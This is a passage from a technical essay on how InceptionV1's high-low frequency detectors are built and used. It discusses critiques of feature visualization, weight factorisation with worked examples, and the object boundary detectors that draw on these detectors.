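For example, two neurons could have the same most exciting picture, textured on the left and smooth on the right, even if one responded to nothing else and the other responded almost as strongly to plain red patches. Their visualizations would be identical. Borowski and her colleagues raised a milder form of this worry, noting that a feature that brings a neuron to 70 per cent of its maximum may go unnoticed.

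The theorem shows that the second neuron could exist, but gives no reason to think that training often produces one. It also assumes that the observer has only the two extreme images. Someone who has also seen the photographs and the tuning curves knows how the neuron responds to many other images, though still a very small fraction of all possible ones.

Geirhos and his colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They made visualizations for neurons in the last layer, each of which stands for one category, and compared the activity each visualization causes in every earlier layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same category. A score of 1 means that the visualization resembles those photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of some other category do. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds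 of the network and rose only in the last third. A picture optimised for "cat" therefore activates the cat neuron through different activity in earlier layers than a photograph of a cat does.

This is a serious problem for visualizations of late neurons. It is less clear how serious the problem is for a neuron in mixed3a, because only three layers lie between that neuron and the pixels, and the researchers tested only pictures made for the last layer. They also acknowledge that a good visualization might differ from photographs in its low-level features. A similar check for a high-low frequency detector would compare the activity in conv2d2 for the optimised picture with the activity for the crops of the microphone and the hummingbird.

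Other evidence also suggests that optimised pictures push neurons into an unusual state. Borowski and her colleagues found that these pictures excite neurons about ten times as strongly as the most exciting photographs do. When they stopped the optimisation at the level that photographs reach, the pictures had weak colours and hardly any recognisable features. The clear pictures in publications therefore show what drives a neuron to activations that photographs don't produce. Geirhos and his colleagues altered a network so that its visualizations showed whatever they chose, while its accuracy on photographs barely changed. There is no reason to suspect such tampering in InceptionV1, but the result proves that a network's behaviour on optimised pictures can differ from its behaviour on photographs.

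A stronger response doesn't necessarily mean a clearer picture. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes applying feature visualization to a model that predicts brain activity. For the fusiform face area, which physiologists already knew responds to faces, repeated runs all produced face-like images, but the run with the strongest response did not produce the clearest face. The match with known physiology counts in favour of the method. But the paper recommends choosing a representative image by eye from several runs, and when nobody knows the right answer, that choice could simply reflect what the researchers expect.

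Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) have tried to keep the pictures closer to natural images. In *VITAL*, they collect the photograph crops that excite a neuron most, measure how strongly and how often earlier neurons respond to them, and optimise a picture until it produces the same distribution of responses, rather than maximising the neuron's response. Repeating a pattern far more often than it occurs in real photographs therefore no longer raises the score. They also give more weight to the earlier neurons that matter to the one under study, so that grass, for example, doesn't appear in the picture of a bird's beak.

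People found the results easier to understand than older visualizations. But these pictures are built to resemble the dataset examples, which partly explains any agreement between the two methods. The older pictures are harder to read, but they provide a more independent check because they start from noise and don't use dataset examples.

Dataset examples have a statistical weakness of their own, according to Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. A researcher who collects images above some cutoff gets many that are only just above it, and a slightly different cutoff can bring in different images and suggest a different meaning. Zhou and colleagues propose sampling images without a cutoff, with a probability proportional to

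p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

where p(x) is how likely the image x is among natural images, s(x) is the neuron's or feature's response to it, and β sets how strongly to favour exciting images. With β at zero, the samples are ordinary images, and as β grows they shift gradually towards exciting ones.

They tested the idea on a simple two-dimensional model and measured how far the set of samples shifts when the researcher asks for a slightly stronger response. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap), the shift at the highest response level they tried was 0.035 with a cutoff and 0.019 with gradual weighting. At the lowest level, the shifts were closer, at 0.017 and 0.013. The problem is therefore worst for the extreme images that researchers usually publish, such as the crops for neuron 136. Tuning curves avoid it because the experimenter chooses the images and plots both weak and strong responses.

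### How far agreement between methods answers the critics

Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors and wrote that all seven could be adapted to high-low frequency detectors, for which they "collectively provide strong support". Three of the seven are tests with optimised pictures, photographs and drawings. A fourth is to rotate a photograph until one neuron in the family stops responding and the next one starts, though Schubert and his co-authors published this test for high-low frequency detectors only with drawings. The other three depend on the network's weights. Olah and his colleagues considered the combination of optimised pictures and photographs a strong argument by itself, because optimised pictures show what causes the neuron to respond and photographs show whether it also responds to something else in practice.

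Geirhos and his colleagues similarly recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and only in combination with other methods, such as photographs. In this case the drawings confirmed the hypothesis.

The agreement between the three methods is persuasive because they go wrong for different reasons. Optimisation can fill a picture with artefacts that a photograph of a hummingbird doesn't contain. Photographs mix frequency with focus, colour and the edges of objects, but optimisation starts from noise and need not reproduce that mixture, and the drawings contain no objects. All three methods would be unlikely to point to a contrast in frequency if the neurons detected something else.

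But these methods are less independent than they sound. The same small group interpreted all the images, and it designed the drawings after forming the hypothesis. Nobody reports showing the crops to people who hadn't heard of high-low frequency detectors and asking them what the images had in common. All three methods could also have missed a half-strength response to something unrelated, because the optimised pictures and photograph crops show only what excites a neuron most, and the drawings contain only the stimulus the researchers had in mind. Olah and his colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for curve detectors, saying that the evidence doesn't fully exclude a rare second stimulus, or one that causes weaker responses.

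How much the critics' results matter therefore depends on the claim. Photographs and drawings, without feature visualizations, are enough to show that a contrast in frequency excites these neurons and that each neuron responds to it only at certain orientations. The finding that the neurons aren't boundary detectors doesn't depend on visualizations either. The argument that nothing else excites the neurons does, because it relies on the diverse visualizations, and the critics are right that pictures of the strongest response can't establish that. A better test would take photographs from the whole range of a detector's responses, including the weak ones, and count how many contain a border between fine texture and a smooth area.

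## Evidence from incoming weights: how the detector is built

A neuron in mixed3a receives input from the rest of the network only through its incoming weights, so these weights limit what can excite it, even for images nobody has tried. Schubert and his co-authors studied these weights to find out how InceptionV1 builds its high-low frequency detectors, and in particular where the detectors get their orientation.

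### Two possible origins of orientation

Suppose a picture is textured on the left and smooth on the right. Rotating it a quarter turn clockwise moves the texture to the top, so the detector that responded before stops responding and another in the same family responds instead. In an idealised family with one detector for each of four directions, the responses might change from (8, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 8, 0, 0), which are the same values shifted by one position.

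Mathematicians call this property equivariance and write it as

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

where x is the picture, g is the rotation and f(x) is the list of responses. On the left-hand side, g turns the picture. On the right-hand side, it reorders the list. A neuron is invariant if turning the picture doesn't change its response at all, so that f(g · x) = f(x). Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, applied the term to families of neurons, with the warning that real families fit the definition only approximately. Some have a gap where one version is missing, and a single neuron may be wired a little differently from the rest.

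Schubert and his co-authors considered two ways the family could have formed. One is inheritance, in which mixed3a would pass on signals from neurons in the previous layer, conv2d2, that already respond to a border between fine and coarse texture at particular angles. At the extreme, each detector would copy one earlier neuron. It could also refine a cruder detector of the same kind, much as the network builds its larger curve detectors from smaller ones.

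Under the alternative, arrangement, conv2d2 contains only neurons that respond to fine texture or to smoothness at any angle, and nothing like a high-low frequency detector. The orientation arises in mixed3a because a detector there gives these neurons different weights in different places. The researchers called inheritance the "Equivariant→Equivariant" hypothesis and arrangement the "Invariant→Equivariant" hypothesis.

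A detector could inherit its orientation from neurons in conv2d2 or get it from the spatial arrangement of its inputs from those neurons. Both would produce the same behaviour, so photographs, optimised pictures and tuning curves can't distinguish between them, but the weights can. If orientation is inherited, detectors with different orientations should take input from different conv2d2 neurons. If it comes from arrangement, they should take input from the same neurons in different layouts. Inheritance was a real possibility because a handful of conv2d2 neurons do respond to different textures on the two sides of their receptive field.

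### The weights from conv2d2

Szegedy and colleagues designed InceptionV1 to first shrink the 192 maps from conv2d2 by max pooling. A layer of 1×1 grids of weights then combines the 192 maps into 96, and a layer of 3×3 grids turns those into 128 of the 256 neurons in mixed3a. The 96-map layer, called a bottleneck, saves computation. Because of it, the network doesn't store a single grid of weights for each pair of neurons in conv2d2 and mixed3a.

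Bottleneck neurons are hard to interpret. With so much information squeezed into so few of them, they are often polysemantic, which means that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Voss and colleagues recommend skipping the bottleneck and working out how each neuron before it affects each neuron after it. If a neuron in conv2d2 has a weight of 2 to a bottleneck neuron, and the bottleneck neuron has a weight of 3 to the detector at some position, that path contributes 2 × 3 = 6. The sum over all paths is the expanded weight:

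W_j(x, y, c) = Σ_b V_j(x, y, b) × R(b, c)

Here c is a neuron in conv2d2, b is a bottleneck neuron, R(b, c) is the weight between them, and V_j(x, y, b) is the weight from b to detector j at position (x, y). In practice, the researchers remove every nonlinear step (such as ReLU) or replace it with the closest linear one, then have the computer calculate how much the detector's total would change if the earlier neuron became slightly more active. They do this instead of multiplying the grids themselves.

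If we leave pooling aside, each detector has a three-by-three grid of expanded weights for each of 192 neurons, or 1,728 weights. Schubert and his co-authors looked at the largest ones first. For detector 110, most of these come from two groups of neurons in conv2d2. One group excites the detector when active on the left and inhibits it when active on the right, and the other does the opposite. One of the groups responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

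The researchers were then surprised to find the same two groups of neurons behind all the other high-low frequency detectors. They illustrate this with the weights from eight neurons in conv2d2 to detectors 110, 112 and 136. The angle of the layout changes from one detector to the next.

This is what we would expect if the orientation of high-low frequency detectors came from the layout of their weights. There is also good evidence that they don't inherit it from their input neurons, because InceptionV1 contains other families that do, and their weights look different. Olah and colleagues described how a curve detector in mixed3b is excited by earlier curve detectors with a similar orientation and inhibited by those with the opposite one. Between curve detectors at different angles, both the layout of the weights and the choice of input neurons change, whereas between high-low frequency detectors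 only the layout changes. The equivariance article treats this second kind of circuit as probably the simplest that can produce an oriented family.

InceptionV1 also combines neurons that respond to colour in general with neurons that respond to its absence, in the same way, to form detectors for colour on one side and black and white on the other. The pattern can also run in reverse, with several detectors for a border between green and purple at different angles feeding neurons that respond to green surrounded by purple, or purple surrounded by green, whatever the angle.

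The claim about the two groups involves some judgement. The researchers sorted the weights by eye, described them as falling "roughly" into two categories, and showed only the strongest in their pictures. They wanted a way to check that the groups were real.

### Splitting the weights into two factors

The check was a factorisation, a method that rewrites a large table of numbers as a combination of a few simple patterns. Schubert and his co-authors applied it to the weights of six detectors. In symbols, the weight of detector j at position (x, y) from neuron c is approximately

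W_j(x, y, c) ≈ Σ_k S_jk(x, y) × C_k(c)

where k runs over two factors. C_k(c), the channel factor, is the share that neuron c has in factor k, and it is the same for every detector. S_jk(x, y), the spatial factor, is the weight that detector j gives to the whole of factor k at one position. The shares in C can't be negative, but the spatial weights in S can have either sign.

A made-up example with two detectors and four input neurons shows the idea. To keep it short, each detector has only a left, a middle and a right position:

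```
                detector 1           detector 2
               (texture left)       (texture right)
               L    M    R          L    M    R
  fine A       4    0   -4         -4    0    4
  fine B       2    0   -2         -2    0    2
  coarse C    -3    0    3          3    0   -3
  coarse D    -1    0    1          1    0   -1
```

One factor contains neurons A and B with shares of 4 and 2, and the other contains C and D with shares of 3 and 1. Detector 1 weights the fine factor by 1, 0, −1 and the coarse factor by −1, 0, 1. Detector 2 reverses these signs. Multiplying each neuron's share by its factor's spatial weights reproduces every number in the table.

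Using factors reduces the count of numbers only slightly in this example, but greatly in the network. There, six detectors with three-by-three grids have 6 × 9 × 192 = 10,368 expanded weights. Two factors describe them with 2 × 192 shares and 6 × 9 × 2 spatial weights, or 492 numbers in total. Such a short description would have fit poorly if the detectors had drawn on different inputs.

The general method is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which ordinarily allows no negative numbers in either factor. Schubert and his co-authors used a one-sided version that allows them in the spatial layout but not in the shares, because a detector has to be able to inhibit as well as excite. Non-negative shares are easier to interpret because a neuron either belongs to a group to some degree or doesn't, and all the information about excitation and inhibition is in the spatial layout. *Constructing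 Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies a one-sided factorisation to language models for a similar reason: non-negative numbers can only add parts together, not cancel one against another.

The restriction on signs also helps explain why there are two factors. In the made-up table, one factor would be enough if shares could be negative. Shares of 4, 2, −3 and −1 for the four neurons, combined with the single layout 1, 0, −1, would reproduce all the weights of detector 1. Because shares can't be negative, the coarse neurons need their own factor.

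Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that any table that an unrestricted factorisation can reproduce with r factors needs at most r + 1 factors when one side has to be non-negative. Almost any table with a simple structure will therefore fit well despite the restriction. A good fit shows that the detectors share their inputs in fixed proportions, but not that one group stands for high frequency and the other for low, because the arithmetic would be the same whatever the neurons responded to.

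The two mathematicians also proved that finding the best approximation is NP-hard even with a single factor, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Programs usually start from a guess, find the best spatial weights with the shares held fixed, then find the best non-negative shares with the spatial weights held fixed, and repeat the two steps until the numbers settle. A different guess can lead to a different answer. This is less of a concern for the high-low frequency detectors, because the factorisation found the same two groups that the researchers had already picked out by eye. But the researchers don't report how closely the two factors reproduce the weights, or what a third factor would have contained.

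Researchers have since used one-sided factorisation beyond vision, as an alternative to the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, reports that the two methods do about equally well in small evaluations, but that researchers have made few systematic comparisons at large scale. These later studies factorise a network's activity on many inputs, whereas Schubert and his co-authors factorised a network's weights, which required no images.

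### What the factors respond to

The researchers named the two groups the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency. Neither factor is a neuron in the network. Each is a weighted mixture of neurons in conv2d2, and these are the five largest shares in each, together with the result of repeating the factorisation one layer further back:

| Factor | Largest shares in conv2d2 | Largest shares in conv2d1 |
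|---|---|---|
| HF | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
| LF | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

Shares can be compared within a row but not between rows, because doubling every share in a factor and halving its spatial weights leaves their product unchanged. In conv2d2, the fifth neuron of the HF-factor has 59 per cent of the share of the first, and the fifth neuron of the LF-factor has 77 per cent. So the detectors draw on several neurons in the layer to measure fine texture, and draw more evenly on those that measure smoothness.

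The weights alone were not enough to justify the factors' names, so Schubert and his co-authors made a feature visualization for each factor by optimising a picture to excite the whole mixture of neurons. One visualization showed a generic fine pattern and the other a generic coarse one. But the HF-factor might still have responded to one particular fine pattern rather than to fine patterns in general.

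So the researchers drew test images again. The images for the detectors had contained two frequencies, one on each side of a border. A factor has no border to detect, so each new image contained a single frequency, with a wavelength between a tenth of the image's width and its full width. They also rotated the pattern. Both factors' responses depended on the frequency and changed little with rotation. When the researchers averaged the responses over all rotations, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones.

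The drawings therefore tested both parts of the arrangement hypothesis, that the inputs measure frequency and that they have little orientation of their own. The researchers attribute part of the remaining effect of rotation to the drawings, which they built from cosine waves at right angles, so the texture changed slightly as it turned. They tested the mixtures rather than individual neurons, so some neurons in a factor may prefer particular orientations that cancel out in the sum. This would not change where the detectors get their orientation, because every detector receives the same sum.

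In the spatial weights of each of the six detectors, the HF-factor excites one side and inhibits the other, and the LF-factor does the reverse. Wherever one factor has a positive weight, the other has a negative weight of about the same size. A weighted sum with equal and opposite weights is a weighted sum of the difference, so the detectors come close to measuring a single quantity, HF activity minus LF activity, and comparing it across a border.

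### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and not weights from InceptionV1. They describe a detector for texture on the left and smoothness on the right:

```
   HF weights          LF weights
  1   0  -1          -1   0   1
  2   0  -2          -2   0   2
  1   0  -1          -1   0   1
```

Suppose the HF-factor has an activity of 1 on textured areas and 0 on smooth ones, and the LF-factor has the reverse. When a border runs down the middle column, both have an activity of 0.5 in that column.

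With texture on the left and smoothness on the right, the activities are

```
   HF activity         LF activity
  1  0.5  0           0  0.5  1
  1  0.5  0           0  0.5  1
  1  0.5  0           0  0.5  1
```

The HF-factor contributes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, all from the left column, and the LF-factor contributes 4, all from the right. The total is 8, half from texture on the left and half from smoothness on the right.

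On uniform texture, the HF-factor contributes 4 from the left and −4 from the right, and the LF-factor contributes 0, so the total is 0. If the border is mirrored, so that the smooth side is on the left, each factor contributes −4, and ReLU sets the total of −8 to 0.

A brightness step between two smooth areas also gives 0, because the LF-factor contributes −4 and 4, which cancel, and the HF-factor contributes nothing. In a real network, a sharp step might excite some fine-texture neurons along the step, but the step lies in the middle column, where the weights are zero.

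The HF weights are those of the Sobel filter, but the two detectors respond to different patches. For brightness, the Sobel filter's input is again 10 for white and 0 for black, and the texture has the same average brightness as the smooth area beside it:

| Patch | Sobel filter on brightness | High-low frequency detector |
|---|---|---|
| Texture left, smooth right | 0 | 8 |
| Smooth left, texture right | 0 | 0 |
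| Uniform texture | 0 | 0 |
| White left, black right, both smooth | 40 | 0 |

Schubert and his co-authors remarked in passing that a 1-2-1 pattern in each column of the real weights was "curiously reminiscent" of the Sobel filter. Later research on other networks makes the resemblance less surprising. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) examined ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network that filters each map separately before mixing the maps. Researchers had already reduced millions of filters from such networks to eight shapes, which appear at every depth. Six of the eight measure a difference between one side and the other. When Lindeberg and his colleagues replaced the learned filters with idealised versions of these shapes, the network was almost as accurate as before. Grids that subtract one side from the other are thus a standard part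 of these networks, and a high-low frequency detector is unusual in the quantity it subtracts.

The example also shows why each detector responds only within a limited range of angles. If the border is turned by 45 degrees, so that the texture fills the upper left corner and the activities are 0.5 along the diagonal, the total falls from 8 to 6. At 90 degrees, with texture above and smoothness below, the left and right columns are identical and the total is 0. Beyond 90 degrees, the total is negative. A neuron with these weights would therefore have one broad peak in its tuning curve and would be silent for half the circle. The other detectors in the family cover the other directions, and only their spatial weights need to differ.

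The weights are also evidence against the possibility, left open by the photographs, that these neurons compare local contrast rather than frequency. A neuron that compared only contrast should be excited by every kind of pattern on its preferred side, but coarse patterns there inhibit the high-low frequency detectors. In the example, a bold coarse pattern on the left and a blank area on the right that excites neither factor give a total of −4, which becomes 0 after ReLU, whereas a neuron that compared contrast would respond strongly.

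### What the analysis leaves out

Expanded weights describe a simplified network. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, the real network applies max pooling and then ReLU in the bottleneck, but the analysis drops both. Schubert and his co-authors concede that removing nonlinear steps is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior", but defend it as a reasonable guide to what would have happened if an earlier neuron had been active.

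To see what might go wrong in the worked example, suppose a single bottleneck neuron computes HF activity minus LF activity, and the detector applies the Sobel weights to its output. The expanded weights are then exactly the ones above. But ReLU turns the bottleneck neuron's output of −1 on smooth areas into 0, so smoothness on the right no longer adds anything, and the total for the preferred border is 4 instead of 8. The other three patches in the table still give 0.

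So the simplification would exaggerate the role of smoothness without changing which of these four patches excites the detector. It could change the result for rarer images. With a blank area on the left and a coarse pattern on the right, the expanded weights give a predicted total of 4, but the version with ReLU gives 0. How closely InceptionV1 matches this example depends on its actual bottleneck neurons. If other bottleneck neurons compute the opposite difference, LF minus HF, the contribution from smoothness is preserved.

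For this reason, the symmetry between the two factors is weaker evidence about the network's behaviour than it looks. The tuning curves don't have this weakness, because the researchers obtained them by running drawings through the complete network, including its nonlinear steps. Both the curves and the expanded weights support the main point, that each detector responds to a change in frequency at a limited range of angles.

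Voss and colleagues describe a case where expanded weights fail completely. Neuron 345 in mixed3b responds to a vertical border whichever side the texture is on, because it takes input from high-low frequency detectors of both polarities. Adding the example's HF weights to those of its mirror image gives zero at every position. Fine texture excites neuron 345 through one detector or the other, but someone who looked only at the expanded weights from conv2d2 would conclude that it has no effect. This cancellation doesn't arise for the high-low frequency detectors themselves, because each favours one polarity.

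Schubert and his co-authors note a separate problem with the bottleneck. If one of its neurons already adds up the fine-texture neurons of conv2d2, every detector that uses it would receive those neurons in the same proportions. The factorisation would then recover a clean HF-factor partly because the bottleneck had already grouped them. Still, the bottleneck can't have forced the result. The six detectors have 54 positions between them, and a bottleneck with 96 neurons allows a different mixture of inputs at every one. Similar factors also appeared in networks without such a bottleneck.

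At least one neuron in conv2d2 doesn't fit the scheme. Neuron 181 responds to a contrast between two textures, so it has its own spatial structure, and a detector could inherit an orientation from it. If detector 70 did so, the weights from neuron 181 would form a solid positive stripe down the middle, where the border lies. The researchers found instead that the weights follow the layout of the HF-factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. They guess that neuron 181 contributes because it responds more strongly to high frequencies. The possible bias means that at least one detector may still inherit a small part of its orientation.

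Many of the other weights are too small to study one by one. Voss and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on its long tail of small weights. A second cause of excitation could be spread thinly over dozens of inputs and not show up in pictures of the strongest weights or in a factorisation into two groups.

The larger weights do point to a possible second cause, colour. Schubert and his co-authors noticed that the HF-factor and some of its neurons, such as number 123, respond slightly to bright greens and magentas. Optimising for the strongest response will use any colour that adds to it, which may be why the optimised pictures are green and magenta on the textured side. If so, a plain green patch on that side could also excite a detector a little without any texture, but the researchers report no test with plain colours.

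## What later neurons do with the signal: object boundary detectors

A neuron's responses and incoming weights can show what it detects, but not how the rest of the network uses the result. Its outgoing weights are separate evidence of that use, and Olah and colleagues count them as one of their seven arguments. If a neuron detects curves, then curves should be useful to the later neurons that rely on it, as they are to circle and spiral detectors. Likewise, high-low frequency detectors should connect most strongly to neurons in the next layer, mixed3b, for which a change in frequency is useful.

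It is easy to misjudge a neuron's function without looking at its outputs, as Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) showed in *Network model of shape-from-shading*. They trained a small network to estimate the curvature of a surface from its shading. According to an account in the Society for Neuroscience's *Short Course on Computational Neuroscience* (1987), the training set consisted of 2,000 images of curved surfaces without sharp boundaries. Most of the 27 neurons in the middle layer still came to resemble the edge and bar detectors of the visual cortex. Their function became clear only from their connections to the output layer, which Lehky and Sejnowski called a neuron's "projective field". Some neurons indicated the direction in which the surface curved most, and others indicated whether it was convex or concave.

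They had chosen the meaning of every output neuron in advance. Nobody assigned meanings to the neurons in mixed3b, so the outgoing weights of a high-low frequency detector are only as informative as the researchers' interpretation of the neurons they connect to.

### The strongest connections to mixed3b

For *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and his co-authors ranked the neurons in mixed3b by how strongly they connect to the whole family of high-low frequency detectors. They measured this with the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of a neuron's squared weights from those detectors. Eight of the top 20 neurons take part in some sort of boundary detection. Of these, the researchers mostly discuss the object boundary detectors.

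It is hard to judge how striking eight out of 20 is, because the researchers don't say how many of mixed3b's 480 neurons take part in boundary detection. If a tenth did, chance would put about two of them in the top 20, and if a third did, six or seven. The labels also aren't fully independent of the weights. The InceptionV1 researchers considered how a neuron is built when naming it, so strong input from high-low frequency detectors may be one reason they called some of the eight boundary detectors.

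High-low frequency detectors also connect strongly to neurons that detect bumps and divots, line-like and curve-like shapes, and at least one pattern and one texture. Neuron 365 detects an hourglass shape. Neuron 276 is a centre-surround texture detector, which compares the texture in the middle of its receptive field with the texture around it. It also relies heavily on earlier centre-surround and texture neurons.

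### Neuron 345, cue by cue

Neuron 345 in mixed3b detects vertical object boundaries, and four kinds of earlier neuron excite it. Edge detectors signal a step in brightness, and colour contrast detectors signal a difference in colour between the two sides. End-of-line detectors respond where a line stops, which often happens at a boundary because a nearer object hides the rest of the line. The positive weights from high-low frequency detectors form a vertical line, so these detectors excite neuron 345 most when the change in frequency runs along the boundary it detects.

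None of these cues is reliable alone. A shadow creates a sharp change in brightness in the middle of a lawn, a printed shirt is full of colour contrasts, and the MP3 player's metal and screen differ in frequency although they are parts of one object. Researchers who study animal vision also treat boundary detection as combining cues. Mély, Kim and colleagues (2016) considered brightness, colour, motion and the difference between the two eyes' views. InceptionV1 receives a single still photograph, so it cannot use motion or a second view, but it can use a change in focus.

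### Ignoring polarity

An object boundary detector has to respond whether the textured object is on the left or the right. Each high-low frequency detector responds to only one of these arrangements, so a boundary detector needs input from both kinds. Schubert and his co-authors grouped the high-low frequency detectors by the angle of the border, regardless of which side has the texture, and compared the weights connecting them to four object boundary detectors (neurons 345, 376, 368 and 151). Within each group, the weights were very similar.

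The detector in the earlier worked example had a total of 8 for texture on the left and smoothness on the right, and −8 for the mirror image, which ReLU turned into 0. A second detector with the opposite weights has the reverse totals. A later neuron that adds the two outputs gets the following:

| Patch | Detector for texture on the left | Detector for texture on the right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
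| Texture left, smooth right | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Smooth left, texture right | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Uniform texture | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum signals a vertical change in frequency in either direction. ReLU must come before the addition, or the totals of 8 and −8 would cancel.

The neurons in conv2d1 that add a Gabor filter to its negative get their tolerance in the same way, and complex cells may too. Similarly, the output neurons in Lehky and Sejnowski's shading network combined middle-layer neurons that preferred the same orientation but had their positive and negative stripes in different places, so the output neurons responded equally well to a bar of light anywhere in the receptive field. The neurons in conv2d1 can only combine inputs at one position, whereas neuron 345 also adds up evidence along the length of a boundary.

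InceptionV1 treats colour similarly. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues describe line detectors that respond more strongly when the colours on the two sides of the line differ. These detectors respond to contrasts of every hue, so green beside purple excites them as much as purple beside green. The network repeatedly detects specific cases and then discards the difference between them. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases" in their account of neurons for dogs' heads facing left and right.

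### Combining the cues

The same numbers can show what a neuron gains from a second cue. Suppose it adds the outputs of the two high-low frequency detectors to those of the two Sobel neurons, with a weight of 1 for the frequency pair and 0.2 for the brightness pair:

| Patch | From brightness | From frequency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard beside plain grey | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| White beside black, both smooth | 8 | 0 | 8 |
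| Checkerboard beside black | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Uniform texture | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The brightness cue is weaker in the third row because the checkerboard's average brightness is halfway between black and white. The total is still the highest in the table because both cues are present.

The bias, the constant a layer adds before ReLU, determines whether one cue is enough. With a bias of 0, this neuron responds to either cue alone, but with a bias of −8 it responds only to the checkerboard beside black. Schubert and his co-authors describe the frequency signal as one piece of evidence that an object has ended, but they don't report how many cues neuron 345 needs or how strongly it responds to each alone.

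The example also suggests why pictures of these neurons are misleading. An image that excites the neuron as strongly as possible will contain every cue at once, but a person looking at it notices an edge. The photographs are misleading too, since most object boundaries involve some step in brightness. Object boundary detectors therefore look like edge or curve detectors in these pictures, and researchers found the other cues by examining the weights.

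Besides examining the weights, researchers could look for such a combination by showing neuron 345 drawings with one cue each, such as a border between a textured area and a smooth one with no step in brightness or colour. This would test, in the complete network, the interpretation of the weights, but Schubert and his co-authors published drawings only for the high-low frequency detectors and their two factors.

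### Inhibition as a sign that an object continues

High-low frequency detectors also inhibit some neurons in mixed3b. Schubert and his co-authors interpret this inhibition as a check that a region is continuous. Their example is neuron 314, a double boundary detector. Its weights depend on the angle of the change in frequency but hardly on which side has the higher frequency. Detectors excite the neuron where their angle matches that of the boundary it detects. Detectors for a border that would interrupt the object inhibit the neuron where the object should continue.

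A fence post in front of a blurred field has two long boundaries with the same wood between them. If a change in frequency cuts across the wood, the post probably ends there, or the picture shows something else. Using the numbers above, the two sides of the post might contribute 8 each, and a border across the post with a weight of −1 would reduce the total from 16 to 8.

This makes inhibition a rather indirect signal of continuity. An unbroken surface, such as a blank wall, would avoid inhibiting the neuron but would not excite it. Similarly, a colour contrast at right angles to the line inhibits the line detectors. The published picture of neuron 314 includes only weights chosen to illustrate the pattern, so it doesn't show how consistently the rest follow it.

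### Is boundary detection the "goal"?

In 2020, researchers studying InceptionV1 suggested that boundary detectors seem to be the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors. "Goal" is shorthand for the argument that, during training, an early feature should form only if later layers can use it to reduce the network's errors. Researchers can then ask which later features led the early one to form.

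Entezari and Bair independently proposed a similar role in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (2019). They found neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, that respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred areas. They suggested that these neurons may help separate objects from their backgrounds, but left open how deeper layers use them.

Photographs of birds and insects often show a sharp animal against a blurred background, so blur indicates where the object is as well as where it ends. A neuron that ignores polarity, meaning which side of the boundary is blurred, loses this information. Entezari and Bair found a neuron in the fifth layer of AlexNet that distinguishes the two sides. It responds to blur surrounded by sharp forms and is suppressed by sharp objects surrounded by blur. They thought it might combine signals from earlier boundary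 neurons. InceptionV1 may use polarity in similar ways, for example in centre-surround neurons.

InceptionV1 also has larger high-low frequency detectors in mixed4a, one layer after neuron 345. They can't supply the boundary detectors in mixed3b, because signals in this network only travel forward. They could supply later boundary detectors, but their presence makes it less likely that the network detects changes in frequency only to supply the ones in mixed3b.

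The case for the "goal" rests mainly on the size of the weights, but a large weight isn't always important. A neuron's contribution is its activity multiplied by the weight, so a large weight from a neuron that is rarely active makes little difference. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies the choice of connections in circuit diagrams. They removed small grids of weights from several networks, including an Inception network, and measured how well this preserved a chosen neuron's responses to 2,000 photographs. Keeping the grids with the largest weights preserved the responses less well than keeping those with the highest estimated effect on the neuron.

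The result from Hamblin and his colleagues is only a moderate objection to the ranking by Schubert and his co-authors. Hamblin's group had to choose among connections many layers deep, and a large weight far back in a network may mostly affect other neurons. This is less of a problem for the high-low frequency detectors, which are in the layer directly before the boundary detectors.

Experiments on overall accuracy also give mixed results. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, removed neurons in many combinations from small networks that classify handwritten digits. In networks with about 50 neurons in the hidden layer, trained without a penalty on large weights, the average size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its contribution to accuracy. With such a penalty, the correlation was high. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the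 High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared the largest tenth of individual weights with the tenth that mattered most for accuracy. The overlap was about 25 per cent at most, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance, so a weight's size was only a weak guide to its importance. As a group, though, the large weights mattered much more than random ones. Some ways of altering them reduced accuracy by 45 to 80 per cent, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for random weights.

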